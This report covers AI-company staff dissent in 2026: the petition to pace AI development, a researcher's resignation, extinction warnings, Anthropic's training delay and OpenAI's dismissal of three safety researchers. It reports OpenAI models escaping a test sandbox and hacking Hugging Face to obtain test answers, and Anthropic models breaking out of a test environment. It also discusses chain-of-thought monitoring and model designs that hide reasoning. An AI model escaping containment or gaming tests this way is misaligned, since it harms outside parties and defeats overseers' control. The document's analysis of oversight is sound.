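Hastings-Woodhouse distinguishes between reporting mechanisms, which inform leaders about dissent but place little obligation on them to respond, and resolution mechanisms, which try to settle the disagreement. The NRC's procedure is a resolution mechanism, while OpenAI's route for safety concerns is closer to a reporting mechanism. If the tester who doubted the hacking tests worked under rules like the NRC's, a panel of three experts would examine the tests and say whether they were good enough. The managers could still release the model, but only after receiving the panel's findings.

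An AI company could copy much of the NRC's process, but it would have trouble finding three independent people for the panel. Most experts at an AI company own shares in it, whereas NRC staff do not profit when a reactor opens on time. The company could give a seat to an outside evaluator such as METR, if it trusted the evaluator with confidential results. A surrogate also protects anonymity less well in a small team, where colleagues may recognise whose argument it is. Employees have good reason to want anonymity. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that people have occasionally suffered retaliation for using government dissent channels, even though most agencies forbid such retaliation.

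A panel would also be too slow to help an engineer worried about a test due to start in three days. For urgent dangers, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests letting any member of the technical staff halt a model's training immediately, much as Toyota lets anyone on a production line stop it. Someone could abuse this power to sabotage the project, so a halt of more than about an hour would need a senior person's approval.

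## The July 2026 petition to pace AI development

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of competing AI companies petitioned the US government over the pace of AI development, and some of their executives signed too. An internal reporting channel can only help with problems that the company can fix, so an employee who thinks the whole industry is moving too fast has to take that concern elsewhere.

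### The incident and the statement

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped an isolated environment during a test of their hacking ability, reached the open internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a startup that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were trying to get the answers to the test, Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Hugging Face stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own test, and OpenAI later let two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine its records.

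A week after the disclosure, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and several smaller companies published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They noted that the companies themselves believe they may be close to automating AI research, with AI systems doing much of the work of building better ones. Nobody can predict how much this would speed up progress, but the signatories saw "a real risk" that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. Society might then need extra time to deal with new dangers and strengthen oversight. But competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and no tools exist for slowing down together. The signatories therefore made one request, that the US government support international work on the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development.

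They did not specify the tools. Verification is probably the hardest part, because no company will want to hold back unless it can check that its rivals are doing the same. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, TheZvi points to work by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies catastrophic risks from AI. That work found that outsiders with enough information can reproduce a model's internal calculations exactly. An inspector might use this to check a company's account of what its computers had been doing.

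The signatories did not mention the Hugging Face breach in the statement, though Walker Smith, a data engineer at Meta, called it "a clear and undeniable warning sign" in a comment beside his signature. The breach probably brought in signatures, but the idea of pacing AI development was older. Anthropic had said in June it would be good for the world to have the option to slow or pause dangerous AI work, as Metz and Ghaffary noted in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*.

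### Who signed

The petition had 1,134 signatories on 28 July, the day of publication, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). The petition's website soon showed 1,171, and on 29 July the total was 1,224. By 2 August, Willison (2026) counted 1,324, including Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI to found another AI company.

The GitHub user akrolsmir copied the list of signatories on the first day (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). The 1,134 signatories included 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Of the total, 267 were anonymous. By October the number from OpenAI had risen to 394, according to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom the company had just dismissed.

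Most employees did not sign. Andrew Trask, quoted by TheZvi, divided the number of signatories on the first evening by each company's staff count on LinkedIn and got 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google DeepMind. The DeepMind figure is probably too high, because some of the Google signatories worked in other parts of the company. Jasmine Wang, one of the three dismissed researchers, later gave a total of 1,386 signatories and guessed that this was 8–10% of all staff at frontier companies, according to TheZvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. That would imply only about 14,000 to 17,000 employees across those companies, but Trask found more than 26,000 at just three.

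The signatories were unusually senior. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed with four other co-founders, including the chief science officer, Jared Kaplan. Other signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen; Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao; and two senior people working on AI at Google, Jasjeet Sekhon and Anca Dragan. Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, were not among the named signatories on the first day.

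### How the wording won support

The petition's signatories included people who had disagreed about the Right to Warn letter. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI had criticised the letter in 2024, while William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, who worked at Anthropic by the time of the petition, had signed it.

The signatories could agree despite their different views because they asked for the ability to slow AI development and took no position on whether anyone should use it. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think AI was yet advancing dangerously fast, while Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might soon need an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Danny Sawyer of Google thought an attempt to pace AI might do more harm than good, but signed because a planned attempt would be better than one improvised in a crisis.

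The organisers also worded the petition carefully. "Pacing", a term that Korbak and colleagues credit to Wang, sounds milder than "pause" or "shutdown" and can cover anything from a small delay to a complete stop. TheZvi points out that signatories did not have to endorse any particular view of how AI might cause a catastrophe. The organisers presented their request to the White House as an extension of its existing policy by referring to "work already underway to monitor frontier model releases".

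Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the petition, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had also helped with the wording (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). OpenAI employees who signed were therefore taking much less of a risk than the Google staff who had opposed their employer's military contracts.

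The petition was misunderstood despite its careful wording, including in the headline of Gold's report for CNN, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause".

### Responses from the companies and the government

Anthropic publicly supported the petition. OpenAI said that the world would need to pace AI at some point if development accelerated enough, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government on the necessary tools. Google said only that it was committed to developing AI safely and securely, and Meta declined to comment to CNN.

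The US government was already holding back individual models. Anthropic had suspended two of them for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials had made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6, according to Nolan. But the petition concerned AI development across companies and countries, which controls on individual American models do not address. Altman said on 29 July that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials. In September President Trump hosted technology executives who agreed to follow a voluntary code of conduct on AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts*. The code for American companies is far short of the international effort the signatories wanted, and in October the same newspaper wrote that US regulators were unlikely to intervene.

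Some executives went further than the petition. Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk called for a slowdown in September, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta still wanted to move at full speed. In November Amodei announced in an essay that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

It is hard to credit the petition with much of this. Anthropic had taken its position in June, and Altman said in a podcast released the day the petition was published that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". The Hugging Face breach had alarmed executives as well as their staff. The petition may still have made it easier for executives to say such things, since so many of their colleagues and competitors had publicly said something similar.

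### What colleagues learn from a list of names

John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that AI companies might need to coordinate. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone else knows it, and so on.

An engineer who worries about the pace of AI may keep quiet in a meeting because nobody else seems worried. The others may be keeping quiet for the same reason. If a friend tells the engineer in confidence that half the team agrees, that helps only a little, because the others may still think they are alone and say nothing. A public list of signatures solves both problems, since the engineer can see who signed and knows that the rest of the team can see it too.

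The same applies between companies. Staff at OpenAI might oppose a slowdown because they assume Anthropic would use it to overtake them, and Anthropic's staff might assume the same about OpenAI. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, wrote that coordination becomes possible once people in the US, China and the companies see that the others also want to slow down. The employees who supported Anthropic against the Pentagon in February 2026 had made a similar argument for their own letter.

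The list showed that more than a thousand insiders wanted the option of slowing AI development, but not how many would support using that option, which is what Klingner hoped everyone would see.

### How one missing signature can stop a petition

People often decide whether to sign by looking at how many others have signed. The sociologist Mark Granovetter described this kind of behaviour in 1978 with a threshold model, in which each person joins once a certain number of others have.

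In an invented example, a company's 1,000 employees can sign a public petition. Ten will sign regardless of what others do. The table shows the thresholds for the rest.

| Number of employees | Signatures they need to see first | Total once they have signed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 20 | 10 | 30 |
| 70 | 30 | 100 |
| 200 | 100 | 300 |
| 300 | 300 | 600 |
| 400 | They never sign | 600 |

The first ten signatures bring in 20 more people, the resulting 30 bring in another 70, and the petition ends with 600 names. But if one of the first ten signers is on holiday and doesn't sign, the petition stops at nine names, because the next 20 people are waiting to see ten.

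The employees' opinions are the same in both cases, apart from the one person who is away. Yet a manager would think from 600 names that most of the company was worried, and from nine that hardly anyone was. A short list is therefore weak evidence that the other employees disagree, and the same applies to the roughly 96% of staff in Trask's count who had not signed.

Organisers can avoid the problem by collecting names privately. In the example, with one person on holiday, 599 willing people remain, none of whom needs to see more than 300 signatures. If each promised to sign if at least 300 others did, the organisers could publish all 599 names at once. The real organisers did something partly similar. Employees circulated the petition before publication, and by the end of the first day it had more than four-fifths of the 1,386 signatures that Wang later counted.

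The model leaves out much of what happened in July. For example, it gives every signature equal weight, but an Anthropic engineer who sees Amodei's name learns that signing is safe, and might not learn that from a hundred names on other teams. This may be one reason Anthropic's staff signed at a much higher rate than Google's. But Anthropic also attracts people who worry about AI risk, so the difference doesn't prove that Amodei's signature had this effect.

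In the model, everyone signs by name, but almost a quarter of the actual signatories on the first day were anonymous. They added to the total without taking the risk that makes many people wait for others. The model also keeps each person's threshold fixed, but the Hugging Face breach could have persuaded hundreds of people at once without any of them influencing each other, and softer wording could have had the same effect. People may also be less willing to sign once a petition is plainly succeeding, because one more name hardly matters. That was not true of OpenAI's staff letter in 2023, when almost everyone signed and those who refused stood out. The 2026 petition had signatures from 4% of the workforce, too few for anyone to stand out by not signing.

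### Whether the request was too weak

Nate Soares of MIRI went through the statement clause by clause in comments that TheZvi reproduced. He welcomed the warning about automated research but thought the rest played down the danger. He objected that the opening sentence says a "dramatically better future" is not guaranteed, when many experts think AI has a serious chance of destroying civilisation. He also objected that "emerging risks" could mean models that sometimes hack a company or machines that replace humanity. Soares would have written that society may need the option "to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control".

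TheZvi preferred that sentence too, but replied that the word "stop" would have lost the petition many signatures. This is a good defence if the aim was to show that people with different views agreed on something, but it's hard to tell from a signature what the signatory would accept. Lauren Deason, an engineer at Meta, signed while saying that the ability to pace AI still needed a much clearer definition. A government official who wanted to know whether AI workers would support, say, a six-month limit on training larger models could not find out from this petition.

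### Whether to ask the government or employers

A reader of TheZvi's post argued that employees' letters work when they put pressure on managers, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023, and compared the petition to physicists' unsuccessful appeals against nuclear weapons. Employees have much less leverage over the White House, which does not depend on their work and can ignore them if it doubts their judgement or has other priorities. Another reader, who sometimes talks to policymakers, replied that public statements by credible experts are very useful because they give officials political cover to act.

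The stronger reply is that no employer could have granted the main request. A company that slows down alone may fall behind its competitors. Stephanie Chan of Google and Geoff Penington of OpenAI pointed out that if companies agree to slow down together, they may violate antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors.

But the signatories could also have asked their employers for other things. Schulman wanted the companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. OpenAI had promised to pause development if a model reached the "critical" level of risk in its safety policy, and several outside experts told Fortune that the Hugging Face breach may have met that threshold. OpenAI's staff could have asked the company to say publicly whether it had, which would not have required a rival's cooperation.

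### Executives who signed and kept racing

Amodei and Pachocki signed a warning about a race that their own companies were helping to lead. They could defend this by arguing that the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. A company that races keeps up if its rivals race and pulls ahead if they slow down, so each does better by racing, even if all of them would prefer that everyone slowed down. Someone in that position can sincerely ask for a binding agreement and keep racing until there is one.

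The petition committed nobody to anything, so an executive who never intended to slow down could sign it as easily as one who did. Decisions that involve a sacrifice are better evidence. Altman said that the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its own training, and Amodei's later delay also involved a sacrifice, but neither shows whether their companies would accept a long slowdown enforced by someone else. In September Altman told reporters that greater investment in safety would let OpenAI "continue to progress model capability a lot", which suggests that he was not preparing to stop.

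Ordinary employees are open to the same criticism. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the first and largest stage of model training at Anthropic, signed because a rapid acceleration might be dangerous. Swante Scholz of Google worried publicly that the company was making a catastrophe more likely. Both still worked for these companies when they signed. They may think that a replacement would be less careful, or that they can do more good from inside, but it is also convenient for well-paid people to believe these things.

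### Who would gain from a slower frontier

Any system for pacing AI could favour the companies already in front, which can afford the lawyers and inspections, and a limit on progress might leave smaller rivals permanently behind. The petition's timing made some people more suspicious. Business Today reported that policymakers in Washington were debating restrictions on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and which compete with the models OpenAI and Anthropic sell. Several large technology companies had signed a letter against broad restrictions. Anthropic did not sign it, though Willison quotes its statement that it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models".

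Some signatories shared the worry about power. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his endorsement "conflicted" because he opposed regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Brandon Houghton, also of OpenAI, warned that rules covering only public models could leave the most advanced systems in private hands, without independent scrutiny.

The statement gives this objection only limited support. It concerns the frontier of automated AI development, where the largest companies are, so a limit there would restrict them first. It does not mention open-weight models. But it does not rule out a system that those companies design for their own benefit, and OpenAI had already offered to help build the tools. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines thought that many proposals for a slowdown would concentrate control of AI, but he signed because he expected a system invented during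 a crisis to be worse.

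## Jacob Coxon's resignation and public warnings by serving staff, September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". His posts drew more than 100 million views within days, and several colleagues who stayed in their jobs publicly agreed with him. Coxon and those who responded to him gave their individual views, whereas the July petition was a compromise text. Some of them gave numerical estimates of the danger.

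### What Coxon said

Coxon had spent three years working to make models more capable through pretraining, the first and largest stage of building them. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that he thought the safety work at both companies was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. He said researchers could see the dangers but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped.

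According to a Turkish translation of his posts in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, Coxon thought many people at OpenAI had not really taken in the risk. He said Anthropic's staff understood it well but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. He called this an arrogant gamble that nobody should launch from a private company's chat channels. He was hopeful that American companies could agree to pace themselves, since he thought the Hugging Face breach had made such agreements easier to reach. Preventing a global race, he thought, might require a greater sacrifice, such as a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

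Coxon ended by asking other researchers whether they wanted to start "a superintelligent RL run without a rigorous understanding of its mind", as quoted in Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. RL (reinforcement learning) trains a model by rewarding it for success.

Coxon mainly disclosed what people inside the companies believed. He said that executives and senior researchers chose their words to sound sensible in the press and expressed fear in private. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but feared that it would, because under pressure to race "you have to cut corners". Axios called him a whistleblower, but he revealed no hidden incident, and a regulator would have found little in his posts to investigate.

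Others had resigned with similar warnings but reached far fewer people. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, drew about 1 million in 48 hours. Lichtenberg thinks timing explains much of the difference, because the American public had turned against the industry's data centres during 2026. He also suggests an availability cascade, in which a belief comes to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience isn't evidence of whether he was right.

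### Colleagues who agreed and stayed

Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, two senior Anthropic researchers, replied to Coxon almost at once, and Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) printed their replies. Hubinger leads the company's work on alignment science, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend, and Marks leads its work on overseeing models that may outperform their supervisors. Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind spoke up later that week, and The Irish Times quoted them both. Neel Nanda, also of Google DeepMind, gave his estimate in a video that The Standard reported on later in the month.

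| Who | What they said | Probability | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | AI "could kill us all" | None given | "by the end of the decade" |
| Hubinger | "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" | ">10%" | "within the next decade" |
| Marks | AI "could cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)" | None given | "in the next few years" |
| Nanda | AI could lead to human extinction, a risk he called "ridiculously high" | At least 10% | No date reported |
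| Kirsch | "worried that AI will kill us all" | None given | In the near term, the long term or both |
| Steele | AI companies needed to "slow down" | None given | No date reported |

These statements are personal judgments. Nobody can calculate the chance of human extinction from test results, and none of the six claimed to have done so. The statements are also hard to compare. Hubinger's 10% covers ten years, or about 1% a year if the risk is evenly spread, while Nanda's 10% has no date. Someone who says that AI "could" kill everyone might mean a 1% chance or a 50% chance.

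The six estimates are not independent, because the people who gave them read the same arguments and some share an employer. People who disagreed also had less reason to post. In an online debate in 2025, one OpenAI employee had described the odds of AI killing or disempowering humanity in the next few decades as tiny, and was glad to be speeding the technology up. Marks said that concern generally rises with seniority, but nobody has published a survey that could confirm this.

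Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best, but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". This deserves more weight than his percentage for extinction, which an outsider can guess about as well as an employee can. Hubinger is in a good position to know whether Anthropic has a plan, because he is one of the people who would have to write it.

Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit that week, saw "a meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Ghaffary (2026), in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI*. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

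### Whether the warnings were marketing

Some critics suspect that AI companies talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful, or to attract regulation that only the largest firms can afford. The suspicion was reasonable in September 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public.

Anthropic's staff must stay six months before any equity vests, and Coxon left after four. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation", he told Axios. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but accusing a company of gambling with people's lives is unlikely to raise its share price.

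Colleagues who stayed had a financial interest in their employers, because AI companies pay their staff partly in shares. The evidence that they were sincere comes from what they said in private. The Irish Times reported that after the resignation, one Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat that "Jacob took the group chat public", and another wrote that it was "what we've all been saying". Axios journalists who had talked to dozens of insiders over several months found them increasingly frightened.

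A warning can be sincere and still be wrong or help to sell a product. Axios took the warnings seriously but conceded that they were vague and "impossible to validate or appraise". Employees could best answer that complaint by publishing specific evidence, such as the results of a failed test, but their confidentiality agreements forbid it.

### The frominside.ai videos and the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff

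Nanda's estimate came from frominside.ai, a collection of video testimonies by current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Palisade Research, an AI safety nonprofit, recorded the videos to reach people who do not follow arguments about AI on social media. Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, who works on alignment at OpenAI, said the companies were racing each other "kind of blindfolded". Participants also complained that AI companies celebrated the people who built new models more than those who urged caution.

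Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both companies, disputed the usual defence of racing, saying executives were "overplaying the extent to which this is a pure coordination problem", since any of them could stop. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who refused to sign its exit agreement, told Reuters that senior people had convinced themselves they were "the good guys" and that stopping on their own would make things worse.

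The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which began as an informal project, aims to help workers "hold a company to its safety commitments". Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced it two days after Coxon's resignation. She acknowledged that many people would be wondering whether to leave too, and encouraged those who stayed to ask "how to use your leverage in staying".

Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, published in November, reports that the coalition was already supporting employees and looking at other ways to organise. The essay recommends borrowing from the labour movement without necessarily forming a recognised union. It argues that US labour law could protect staff who jointly made certain safety demands, because those demands are also about working conditions. Audits and the staffing of safety teams affect how people work, for example, and AI that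 improves itself would also take over researchers' jobs. The company could legally fire people who went on strike over demands unrelated to working conditions, but the essay describes it as unlikely to fire dozens of people who are nearly impossible to replace.

The essay also proposes a way around antitrust law, which may prevent rival companies from agreeing to avoid a dangerous technique. Employee groups at those companies could each refuse to work on it instead. This is promising as long as executives stay out of it. In *Allen Bradley v. Local Union No. 3* (1945), the Supreme Court held that a union loses its exemption from antitrust law when it joins with businesses to restrain trade. An executive who privately encouraged staff to refuse could therefore cause the employee groups to lose that exemption.

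### Leaving, speaking out or working quietly

Safety researchers had already argued about these choices in the 2025 online debate. Critics outside the companies thought staff who privately wanted an international ban on superintelligence should say so publicly, even if they stayed in their jobs. They also wanted others worried about AI to distrust anyone who joined a frontier company and kept quiet. Several employees joined the debate, some to endorse a ban or a slowdown and others to explain why they would not.

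People who resign publicly make a sacrifice that is hard to fake. They also stop contributing to work they consider dangerous, and can speak without a press officer's permission. Nate Soares of MIRI argued that policymakers would be much more likely to take notice if alignment researchers resigned all at once, because companies use alignment research to justify carrying on. Nanda doubted this, replying that much of the work of making a model follow instructions looks like alignment research to an outsider, and that most people doing it would stay. An employee can also use resignation as a warning only once, and what they know about unreleased models is soon out of date.

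Staff who speak out without resigning have current knowledge and can keep doing useful safety work, and nobody can dismiss them as bitter former employees. Hubinger's reply suggests that speaking out while staying is possible at Anthropic, at least for someone senior. In 2025 another Anthropic employee described expressing similar views inside the company without much social penalty, but did not expect the same elsewhere. A former employee of OpenAI and DeepMind recalled being vaguely afraid to speak publicly, even when losing the OpenAI job would hardly have mattered.

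Nanda made the best case for working quietly. He thought a ban was politically unrealistic, and that if he publicly called for one, either nobody would notice or he would annoy the people he needed to persuade. In a large company, the press officers who restrict interviews are not the managers who decide which safety techniques go into a model. An insider can learn whom to approach, and might achieve more with a well-argued internal memo than with a post that causes trouble for the press office. His later video is consistent with this, because he had objected to campaigning for a ban, not to saying that the risks were serious.

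Nanda said that companies let employees give interviews if they trust them not to produce an embarrassing headline, and that communications departments often insist on the right to edit a podcast. He expected that someone who broke these rules would lose permission to give interviews, but would risk being fired only if they repeatedly defied instructions. He advised audiences to assume that anyone representing a large company is not saying everything they think.

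That advice is sensible, but it shows the main weakness of working quietly. Officials who want to know how worried the experts are will listen to the people building AI, and may mistake their caution for a lack of concern. Soares thought that researchers help make their employer look safe if they can appear in public only by leaving out their belief that the race is reckless. But one participant warned that if public alarm became the norm, people would feel pressure to exaggerate, and officials would then learn less from their statements.

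Whether an employee should resign depends largely on what they would give up. Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and worked on making models more capable, so he had little influence to lose and good reason to stop. A safety researcher who can point to decisions that changed because of their advice has a much stronger reason to stay. But employees can easily overestimate their influence inside a company, because nobody outside can check it and their salary gives them a reason to believe they have it. An employee could guard against this by writing down in advance which decisions they hope to change, and leaving if they haven't changed any after a year.

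In September 2026, Jacob Coxon's resignation and the public warnings by Hubinger and Marks, who stayed in their jobs, reinforced each other. The warnings made it harder to treat Coxon as a junior employee with a grievance, and the resignation may also have brought Hubinger and Marks's views to people who did not already follow them.

### Bargaining before joining

People with a job offer they have not yet accepted can also influence a company. An anonymous employee of an AI company has advised them to ask for changes at that point, such as a larger alignment team, an independent board or outside audits. The company has just decided it wants them and is very unlikely to withdraw the offer over a polite request. Candidates who decline can tell the recruiter why, and if enough give the same reason, the recruiter will have to explain it to managers. The employee had seen candidates win concessions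 in this way, but gave no verifiable examples.

Amodei describes the same effect from the employer's side in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they rejected. After a few have done so, other companies almost always "become much more interested" in the practice. His account flatters Anthropic but is plausible, because the companies compete for the same few people. Mowshowitz likes the idea in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), but points out that candidates may praise a practice just to seem a good fit, which would mislead Anthropic's rivals about what recruits want.

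Before signing, candidates can also protect themselves by asking the company to remove a lifelong non-disparagement clause or to write its promises not to retaliate into the contract. Both will be much harder to get once candidates have unvested shares and a manager to please.

### The response in Congress

Lawmakers reacted more strongly than they had to earlier warnings from AI company staff, according to *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (The Korea Times). Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate committee overseeing the Commerce Department, called the risk "scary as hell". Representative Anna Paulina Luna, also a Republican, asked for a special session of the House on AI. Democratic senators Mark Kelly, Chris Murphy and Patty Murray called for new rules. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development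 and ban superintelligence (Fortune, 2026).

Some of the legislation they mentioned predated Coxon's posts. Cruz was working on a bill with the Senate majority leader, John Thune, who had said in late July that he had been at it "for quite a while". Six House members had proposed compulsory security audits in July. California's governor signed a law on independent AI auditors the day after the resignation, so the legislature must have passed it beforehand. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to OpenAI that week, but they asked about the behaviour of its agents.

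Coxon probably deserves some credit for how many politicians spoke up, including several who seldom discussed AI. A bill needs their votes as well as those of the specialists who write it. He deserves much less credit for the bills' contents.

### Amodei's essay and Altman's promise

On 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei called for the industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for his change of mind, neither of which is the resignation. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second is that the Hugging Face breach had convinced him that a more capable group of agents, if equally badly aligned, could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to hijack computers across the entire internet.

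Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators such as METR permanent access similar to an employee's, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of AI development. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. The second step needed government help. Constantin (2026) noted in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Amodei wanted an antitrust waiver from the US, but that there was nobody in Europe to ask for one.

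Altman replied the same day that OpenAI would also admit evaluators with employee-like access. According to the blogger Reece's post *Pacing the Frontier*, he added that pacing had been "a primary topic" of discussion at OpenAI "in recent weeks". Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Hassabis expressed support. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed the whole plan. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

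The resignation may have affected the timing of Amodei's publication more than its content. Anthropic had supported the idea of pacing since June, and it had its own incidents to worry about. MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) recalled that Anthropic's models had also broken out of a test environment that summer. Staff may have had more influence in private. Six employees told the *New York Times* that some AI workers were urging top executives to pause development until it had proper safeguards.

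Investors in the planned share offerings might welcome a company that looked responsible, but they would also expect it to stay ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei about the dangers of a commercial race but objected to letting the industry regulate itself, particularly when Amodei's own company was winning and was about to sell shares. Giving evaluators real access would partly answer this objection, because Anthropic would no longer be the only judge of its own conduct.

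Anthropic started to keep that promise. By November METR had reviewed the company's internal data and interviewed its staff, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, although the company's chief executive had called for a slower pace in September.

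### The six-week training delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up the model, from theft. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. He still considered a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Anthropic would also try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones.

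Anthropic's 42-day delay will probably do little to slow AI down, because the company stopped one training run but continued the rest of its research. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

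The 14-day wait could matter more. If Anthropic kept it up as AI took over AI research, the group expects it to delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. All these figures depend on uncertain assumptions about how AI speeds up research. They also measure only time, so they would not include the benefit if Anthropic used the six weeks to prevent the theft of a dangerous model.

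Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* dismisses the announcement as marketing. Anthropic had gone public eleven days earlier, and nobody outside the company could check when it had originally planned to start training. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though index funds also had to buy them that day. But the blog accepts that Anthropic did postpone something, because the company had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" to investors in a filing on 26 October, where a false statement could have had legal consequences.

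That filing shows that Anthropic had decided on the delay within seven weeks of Coxon's resignation, while employees were pressing executives to slow down. Their pressure may have contributed. But Anthropic attributed the delay in the filing to the need to protect its model weights, and no public evidence connects the decision to Coxon or to anyone who spoke up after him.

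## Three dismissals at OpenAI, October 2026

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The company says they mishandled sensitive information and that their views on safety had nothing to do with the dismissals. The three call the stated reasons a pretext. Balesni, a safety researcher, had posted a warning that the chance of AI killing everyone was above 10%. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks kept their jobs at Anthropic after warning that AI could cause human extinction.

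### The leak inquiry

Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator that examined the Hugging Face breach. Balesni, who had helped found another evaluator, Apollo Research, also worked on that investigation. Wang co-led the company's work on safety cases, which set out the evidence that a system is safe.

In 2025, before joining OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni led a paper on chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Staff can read this text to catch a model misbehaving. Researchers call a model monitorable if this works.

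In the summer of 2026, some AI company staff were discussing new model designs that could reason for longer while writing down less of their reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid these designs, and by August Balesni and others had written a similar one inside OpenAI. On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the report "confused", and within weeks the company was looking for the report's source.

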